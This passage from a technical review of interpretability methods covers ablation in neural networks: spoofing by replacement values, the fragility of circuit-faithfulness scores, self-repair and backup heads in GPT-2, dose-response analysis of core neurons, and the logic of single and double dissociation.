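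Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three common types of intervention on language models. They consider a departure harmless if it does not affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, and whether a departure is harmless can depend on what the researcher is claiming. Li and Janson make a similar point about ablation. The other neurons in a layer almost completely determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every ablation creates an abnormal combination of values, but this matters only if later components respond to the abnormality.

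The two cases are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows which pathway an intervention has used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activations. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

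Distance from normal activations was not a useful warning that an intervention had worked for the wrong reason. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen measured how far each altered activation was from the nearest normal one. They then scored how well a larger distance identified the interventions that had worked for the wrong reason, by using a planted pathway. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used the planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than the others.

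In a better test, Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

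In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen trained a search for interventions that would switch the verb between singular and plural, but excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of the search's successes relied on out-of-range activity. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary interventions on the older models, though the test often misses abnormal combinations. Because these interventions tried to produce a particular answer, they are better evidence about whether a component is sufficient than about the damage from an ablation.

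Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, control for the size of the change instead. Mean ablation changes a block's output by some vector. As a control, they add the same vector with its entries shuffled. This control has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. They apply both changes to image classifiers, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

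In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with Mamba layers, the real ablation and the control did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy, averaged over all blocks, was −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. In two models that use only attention, the real ablation of a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the control can detect a block whose content matters.

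The contrast between MambaVision-T and Swin-T is weaker than it looks, because ablating one block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which left little room for the replacement's content to make a difference. Relative to the total drop in accuracy, Kousar and Zia found that content mattered about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T. The shuffled vector is also a false signal, so the control shows how sensitive the network is to any change at that point, but not how much of the damage comes from deletion and how much from spoofing.

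### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

A test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit, often more than a hundred components at once, so the ablation method can matter more than it does for a single component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that a researcher has to make and reports that no two of seven earlier studies made all six the same way.

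| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features | Heads |
| Type of part | Whole components, single connections or complete paths | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions or specific ones | Specific positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
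| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

With these choices, Wang and colleagues found that their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit margin. Miller and colleagues changed the choices one or more at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, while ablating every token position lowered it. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

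Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis keeps those connections only at those positions and ablates everything else. Even on this test, the median score was well over 100%, so odd experimental choices don't fully explain the high scores. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

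Details outside the six choices mattered too. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more three-name sentences to calculate the mean. It was also higher for prompts where the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave", than for prompts where it came second.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the intact model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins before taking the ratio, which here gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they calculated the ratios first.

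An average score can also make a circuit look faithful when it is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others. Reporting the spread of the scores would reveal this. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

### Two correct circuits for one model

Miller and colleagues tested whether only one of these methods finds the true circuit, using a model whose algorithm they knew. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer without training. The compiled model, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

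The model's input has a direct connection to its only active attention head. The program shows that the head uses only the position of each character in the string from this connection. The third character is always in position three, so this information is the same for every input.

Resample ablation replaces the signal on this connection with the signal from another string. This changes the characters but not the positions, so the head still receives everything it needs and the output stays the same. By this test, the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation also deletes the positions, which damages the output, so it places the connection in the circuit. Both results are correct, and they differ because only zero ablation requires the circuit to supply the positions.

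The ambiguity had already affected an evaluation in which Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms for finding circuits. They counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation implies, but the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none recovered the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on individual connections and used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

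Mean ablation alone does not show how much of the loss comes from the replacement value, because the loss can depend on how the researcher computes the mean. Averaging the signal separately at each position keeps information about position that a single average over all positions removes.

### The ablation as part of the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation deletes the information that a name is due, so it suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation suits a researcher who takes it for granted that the model produces a name and wants to know how it chooses between the names. Matched prompts also partly define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the matched prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, the task becomes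 choosing the right name over a random one.

This reply works well for X-Proportion, where the two methods correspond to different questions and each gives a correct answer. It does not explain all of the variation in the IOI scores. No scientific question calls for a mean over few sentences instead of many, because a small sample only makes the estimate less accurate. Ordinary questions don't involve spoofing either, so if a replacement gives later components contradictory signals, the damage is weak evidence of how the model chooses a name, however precisely the researcher describes the method.

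Counterfactual prompts can reduce the contradictions by keeping most of the input fixed. Li and Janson illustrate this with a second task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. All of these prompts follow one template, so even a randomly chosen one has nearly the same words in the same places, and resample ablation does relatively little damage. It does much more damage on the IOI prompts, which come from several templates. Some changes to a prompt make such a close match impossible, such as adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of", which moves every later word by one position.

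Two comparisons support counterfactual replacement, though neither is decisive. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues searched for circuits with one automated method and three replacement values. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the mismatch between the circuits and the full model, where zero is best, was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. However, they also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. In a model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, counterfactual values scored lowest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the search scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual values.

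The second comparison covers methods that try to edit one property of an activation without changing the rest. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited how the language model BERT represents whether a subject is singular or plural, then trained separate classifiers to check the result. Two methods that try to erase the property achieved only 30% and 33% of the intended change, while four that try to reverse it achieved between 73% and 100%. Three of these four also disturbed other information much more than the erasing methods did. The targets are not quite comparable, since reversing a property only requires the classifier to be confident in the other answer, while erasing it requires the classifier to be completely unsure. But the difficulty of erasing a property is relevant to ablation because it suggests that a truly neutral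 value can be hard to find.

### Conclusions that survive a change of method

Some results do not depend much on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ablated each circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on every task, first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.97.

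Zero ablation and mean ablation also had effects of similar size. With one circuit-finding method, ablating a circuit reduced the model's accuracy by 56% under zero ablation and 59% under mean ablation, beyond the reduction from ablating a random set of the same size. For circuits made of neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. The largest differences were in two Llama models, where some neuron circuits mattered less under mean ablation.

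These findings are compatible with Li and Janson's. Ablating a whole circuit often destroys much of the model's accuracy whatever the replacement is, whereas most single components have small effects that spoofing can easily exceed. Agreement between zero and mean ablation shows that the conclusions are not specific to zero ablation, but it doesn't show that either method measures the effect of deletion, because both can include a lot of spoofing.

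Comparing two ablations that use the same replacement may also help, because any spoofing that is the same in both cancels out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small by comparing a head's effect in the intact model with its effect after other heads are removed, using the same replacement vector in both cases. The ranking of heads was stable under zero, mean, resample and random Gaussian replacement.

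*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on different grounds, arguing that abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than they help. So if a circuit still performs well when everything outside it is set to its mean value, mean ablation is unlikely to have made the circuit look better than it is.

This is a reasonable defence of tests of sufficiency, where a bad replacement value can make a circuit look less sufficient than it is, although the scores above 100% show that ablating the rest of a model can sometimes help. The defence does not extend to tests of necessity. When a researcher ablates a component to show that the model needs it, any damage from spoofing counts in favour of the claim, so a bad replacement value can make the component look more necessary than it is.

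### What optimal ablation leaves unsolved

Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may cause some spoofing. If a component always sends a strong, specific signal, there may be no value that means "unknown". Gradient descent may also fail to find the best constant, and the measured effect is then still too large.

Optimal ablation can also make the effect look too small. It chooses the constant that best preserves the model's predictions, and that constant may activate a mechanism the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Liu and Chen's results give some reason for caution, because they show that optimising for the right output can select the wrong mechanism. When they trained a search for successful interventions on models with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its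 successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways, provided that the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. However, they had planted the pathways deliberately, and the search had more freedom than a single constant does.

Researchers who use optimal ablation also have to decide what counts as background. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for most token positions in their single-component experiments, but one constant for all positions when they searched for circuits. In X-Proportion, separate constants could preserve the information about position but a single constant could not, so the two versions would give different results for the same connection. The optimal constant also depends on the dataset. If it is trained only on IOI prompts, it can preserve the information that a name comes next, just as a mean over those prompts can.

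Another limit of optimal ablation is its running time. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that it took too long on their larger models. Even for GPT-2 Small, they used a simpler version that learned the constants before searching for the circuit, instead of learning both together.

Optimal ablation distinguishes wiring A of the toy network from wiring C, but its effect is 4 in both A and B, so it cannot show whether $m$ computed the answer or copied it from $u$.

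## Why can removing an important component do little damage?

Ablation can make a component look more important than it is if the replacement value is bad, or less important if other components can do the same job. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads, the logit margin fell by only 5%. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a component.

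### Two components that share a task

Suppose a network has two components, A and B. Let $v(AB)$ be its performance when both work, $v(A)$ when only A works, and $v(\emptyset)$ when neither does. Performance is 1 if the network does the task fully and 0 if it fails. In an OR arrangement, either component is enough. In an AND arrangement, the network needs both. In an additive arrangement, each component contributes half of the performance.

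Two measures from game theory describe how A and B share the work. The Shapley value is the average amount that a component adds, taken over every order in which a researcher could switch the components on. For A, it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big].$$

The pairwise interaction is the amount by which the pair's joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate contributions:

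$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

The last column of the table is for a network that does the task without using A or B at all.

| Measure | OR | AND | Additive | Neither used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating A or B alone | 0 | −1 | −½ | 0 |
| Effect of ablating both | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR arrangement, A adds 1 only if the researcher switches it on before B. In the AND arrangement, it adds 1 only if it comes after B. A's average over the two orders is one half in both arrangements, so the Shapley value divides the credit evenly. Neither the Shapley value nor the joint ablation can show whether the network can spare A.

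Single ablations separate OR from AND, but they give the same result for OR as for two unused components. The interaction separates OR from AND too, but it is zero both when the contributions add up and when there are none. Together, the single and joint ablations identify all four arrangements. (Researchers who define the interaction in terms of damage instead of performance get the opposite signs.)

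Ablating components in pairs can still miss redundancy. If any one of three components can do the task alone, performance drops only when the researcher removes all three.

### Overdetermination and causal links that do not chain

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these cases to an old problem in philosophy called overdetermination. Ablation relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In its simplest form, the theory says that an event C causes an event E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and the same is true of Billy's, so neither throw counts as a cause under the counterfactual test.

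Removing a neuron can also make little difference if it and another neuron both activate a third whose response levels off, because either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum. The two inputs can have different roles. Mueller gives the example of one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a later neuron predict the names of countries. They might seem interchangeable when tested on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would reveal the difference.

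In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock hits nothing but would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as preempted causes and expects ordinary ablation to find the primary component but not its backup. This is only true if the backup is imperfect, because otherwise ablating the primary component would not change the output.

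Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found a primary component can remove it and see what becomes important. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and the contributions of similar components are usually additive. The two circuits that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 are not a clear example, because deleting one from the full model greatly reduced accuracy. Overdetermination would have left accuracy unchanged.

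Ablation can also miss a component because causation is not always transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Likewise, ablating component A can have almost no effect on the output even when A strongly affects component B and B strongly affects the output.

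A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output may therefore miss those that explain how a circuit's other parts work. An earlier study had found a feature in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that helps it continue numbered lists, but the circuit it identified did not show how the model computes this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new circuit included features that detect particular numbers, which feed into features for sequences of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbered citations, which may only reflect how common citations were in the test data. Measuring effects on intermediate components thus finds more of the mechanism, but also more features specific to the dataset.

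Mueller recommends using varied data and both ablating a component where it is active and activating it where it is not. Like denoising, activating a component can find components in an OR arrangement that ablation misses.

### Early studies of self-repair

In a transformer, the other components often change their behaviour when one fails, which they do not have to do in these examples. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

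McGrath et al. (2023) gave a language model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

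McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the contribution of a later component. In what they call erasure, $f = -x$, so $f$ cancels $x$ and the output is always 0. In what they call self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise, so setting $x$ to zero leaves the output at $u$. In both cases, ablating $x$ raises $f$ by $u$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. A researcher who sees $f$ rise after ablation therefore cannot tell whether the later component has taken over $x$'s role or stopped cancelling $x$ without knowing what that component contributed in the intact model.

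Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the right token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

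Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair is good news for circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides part of their effect, though borderline components can be misclassified.

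They identified two mechanisms. One is the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream before it computes the logits. The model divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the factor after ablation, $S'$, is smaller, and the division enlarges everything that remains. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

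$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation shrinks the factor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The enlargement adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the loss without any other component compensating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model contributed most, rescaling enlarged the rest of the stream 91% of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

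The other mechanism is the loss of erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In the small Pythia model, these neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

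Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup name-mover heads moving names on ordinary text, so these heads do not work only when others fail. They tentatively suggest that many heads can respond to the same cue that a task needs doing, and that the earliest one does the task and signals that it is done. If a researcher removed that head, the cue would remain for a later one. In support of this, the backup heads began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. But the idea cannot cover every head, because induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text, did not seem to have backups.

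### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) uses self-repair to find backups. Removing the three name-movers from GPT-2 Small lowered the average logit margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This ratio would be 1 for additive components and one half for two components in an AND arrangement, so the result suggests partial redundancy.

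The method starts from a set $S$ of primary components that the researcher already knows. It scores each other component $u$ by how much more its ablation matters once $S$ is gone. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after ablating the components in $M$. The effects of ablating $u$ before and after removing $S$ are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

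and the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = V(\delta_{u|S}) - V(\delta_u).$$

Here $V$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance, as it should, because it does not affect the model's predictions. A backup should have a high score, while a component that matters equally in both conditions should score zero.

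The researchers prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always find a backup. Their example is an OR arrangement. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are not. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the change that favours the right answer. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating $b$ does nothing, and a small change to $b$ does nothing either. Both are equally true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and its single ablation must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ the same. With the primary components removed, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $b$, so ablating $b$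 now removes $w$ while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

A second proof shows that the change from $\delta_u$ to $\delta_{u|S}$ is the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the members of $S$, whether in pairs or larger groups. In the example of three components where any one is enough, every pairwise interaction is zero. But if the researcher first removes two of them as $S$, ablating the third destroys the behaviour, and the score detects this effect. However, the researcher must already know which components to put in $S$.

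The researchers then ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 Small and checked whether the eight known backups ranked highest. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a head randomly chosen from the rest. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model, for single heads | 0.665 |
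| Size of a head's effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Damage alone did not explain the result. Removing any of 16 other sets of three heads disturbed the output about as much as removing the name-movers did, but using these sets as $S$ gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Rescaling of the residual stream did not explain the result either, because holding the scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

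Two other comparisons make the 0.941 less impressive. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers and seeing which heads changed, so a method can score well partly by repeating the procedure that produced the labels. A score close to that procedure reached 0.971. A method that removes no heads, and looks instead for heads that tend to be active together, reached 0.93, so a researcher can find these particular backups without ablation. This last result is consistent with the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time.

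Stopping the backups from responding gives better evidence that they cause the repair. After removing the name-movers, the researchers held the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so something else in the model seems to offset part of the loss when they cannot respond. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads fixed instead reduced the margin by 0.90, while holding eight random heads fixed reduced it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The score predicts repair less well elsewhere. In twelve tests on four kinds of attention head, its rank correlation with the measured repair was positive eleven times but averaged only 0.12.

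### Ablations as doses

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that much of what looks like self-repair is present before any ablation. In their main experiments, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in only one detail. They found that in each model one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

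They describe any change to a core neuron by its dose $\lambda$. If $a$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt and $m$ the average of the two, then setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its signal about the verdict, and a dose of −1 reverses the signal. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that $m = 2$. Setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so zero ablation reverses the signal and doubles its strength.

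The common types of ablation therefore give different doses, which vary from prompt to prompt. The dose from mean ablation is close to 0 on average if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be large for a pair whose two activations are similar. In the models' core neurons, it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation tends to give a dose near 1 if the other prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer. Two ablations of the same component can thus give very different doses, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

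Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contributed at each dose. They examined 81 directions, which are mostly single neurons but include parts of attention heads. They chose directions whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth or falsity. To measure a direction's contribution $E$, they held the core at a given dose, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive $E$ means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

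$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant, $\text{own}$, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Ahmad and colleagues call the 16 of these with a positive slope relays, since they pass on the core's signal. They call the other 52, which have a negative slope, counterweights.

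One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B has $\text{own} = -0.33$ and $\gamma = -0.73$ on true statements. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the line gives a contribution of −1.06, so the neuron pushes against the right verdict. At a dose of 0, its contribution is −0.33. It still pushes against the right verdict, but less strongly, because it has less of the core's signal to respond to. A researcher who compared only these two conditions might describe the increase of 0.73 as compensation, but the neuron would push toward the right verdict only if the signal were reversed. At a dose of −1, the line gives +0.40.

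A counterweight of this kind opposes the answer most strongly in the intact model because the core's signal is at full strength there. The models' weights provide some evidence that the counterweight and the core are connected. In the four models, directions whose inputs aligned closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, the alignment does not show whether a slope is positive or negative, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in the earlier study of heads.

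### Do backups switch on?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant components that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of an opposition that was always there. A straight line is consistent with both descriptions. For example, a component with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ would fit the law and still be a dormant backup, because it would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Telling the two apart requires measuring what the component contributes before the ablation, as in the small model of erasure and self-repair.

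In the intact model, the name-mover backups as a group contributed 0.57 directly in favour of the right name, which suggests that it isn't quite right to describe them as either dormant or opposed to the answer. Their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the name-movers.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on this circuit by varying the dose to two name-movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they could respond. Seven of them followed the law, including five of the seven labelled as backups, and all had negative slopes. For a head that supports the right name, a negative slope means only that its support grows as the name-movers' signal weakens. Head 10.7, which suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The slopes of the five backups add up to only −0.31. This sum is inexact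 because the measurements can overlap, but the comparison suggests that weaker suppression contributes at least as much to the repair as the backups do.

The two methods are also suited to finding different components. The score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the size of a component's effect grows, regardless of the effect's direction. The Gemma neuron's effect shrinks from 1.06 to 0.33 when the core loses its signal, so the neuron would probably get a negative score even though it helps to offset the loss. A component with a low score is therefore not a backup, but it may still contribute to self-repair.

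The evidence for the dose law has several limits. The main experiments covered one task, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays depends on how the researchers chose the directions. At doses between those used to fit the line, a slightly curved line predicted the responses better than a straight one. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the responses levelled off. The lines also describe averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements in each model, so a component that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, could still appear to respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are inactive until an ablation switches them on.

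### Facts spread over many neurons

Removing a component can also do little damage because its contribution is small. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and the model's logit margin is 3. Ablating one neuron reduces the margin to 2.5, and the model still answers correctly. A researcher would have to ablate seven of them to make the model answer incorrectly. No neuron is a backup for another or responds to another's loss, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would find that ablating any one of them had no effect.

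Factual knowledge in language models seems to be spread out in this way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report research at Anthropic that tested neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers may still be able to work out how the model recalls it.

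The number of neurons alone does not show whether their contributions add up or whether some can replace others. It would help to compare the effect on the logit margin when all the neurons are removed at once with the sum of the effects when each is removed alone. The two are equal if the contributions are purely additive, and the joint effect is larger if the neurons are redundant.

A neuron can also contribute to more than one fact. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating this neuron could weaken the model's recall of two unrelated facts without causing it to get either one wrong.

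## Does selective damage show that a component is specialised?

A component that helps with one task may also help with most others, as $m$ does in wiring D of the toy network. Researchers therefore test whether a component is specialised by measuring how ablating it affects performance on other tasks too. Both ablation and this reasoning come from studies of brain damage.

### Single and double dissociation

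In a single dissociation, ablating component A harms task 1 but not task 2. This is weak evidence that A is specialised for task 1, because both tasks may depend on the same process, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out. Task 1 may be harder. Suppose A adds 2 to the logit margin on every question in both tasks, and the intact model's margin is 1 on every task 1 question and 6 on every task 2 question. Ablating A lowers these margins to −1 and 4, so the model gets all of task 1 wrong and all of task 2 right, even though A contributed equally to both.

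A double dissociation adds a component B with the opposite pattern. Suppose the intact model scores 95% on both tasks and the ablations give these accuracies:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component A ablated | 55% | 93% |
| Component B ablated | 92% | 60% |

Difficulty alone cannot explain this table. If task 1 were simply easier to disrupt, ablating B should also have harmed task 1 more than task 2.

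The table still leaves open whether A matters more for task 1 than similar components do. Ablating any large set of components removes some of the network's capacity, and a fragile task may suffer whichever set the researcher chooses. The usual control is to ablate a random set of the same size and type. Li and Subramani draw this set from outside the circuit they are testing, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define the circuit's necessity as

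$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 81% after the control ablation and 36% after the circuit is ablated, necessity is 0.5. Without the control, the researcher would have attributed a 60% loss to the circuit.

Ablating a random set of components as a control cannot replace testing a second task, because ablating the chosen set may do far more damage than ablating a random one and still damage every task equally.

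### A double dissociation from one process

Even a perfect double dissociation can come from a single process. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, illustrate this with a brain-imaging study of planning. One region of the left prefrontal cortex responded more when the order of the steps was ambiguous, while its counterpart on the right responded more when people had to search further ahead. A single process could produce this pattern, even though it seems to show that planning involves two.

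But suppose there is only one process, looking ahead, and the left region is most active when people look a few moves ahead and the right region when they look many moves ahead. If ambiguity adds one move and a deep search adds four, the two conditions are different points on one scale, and each region is most active at a different point. Chatham and Badre do not believe the brain works this way, but they argue that some explanation of this kind is always available when there are only two conditions.

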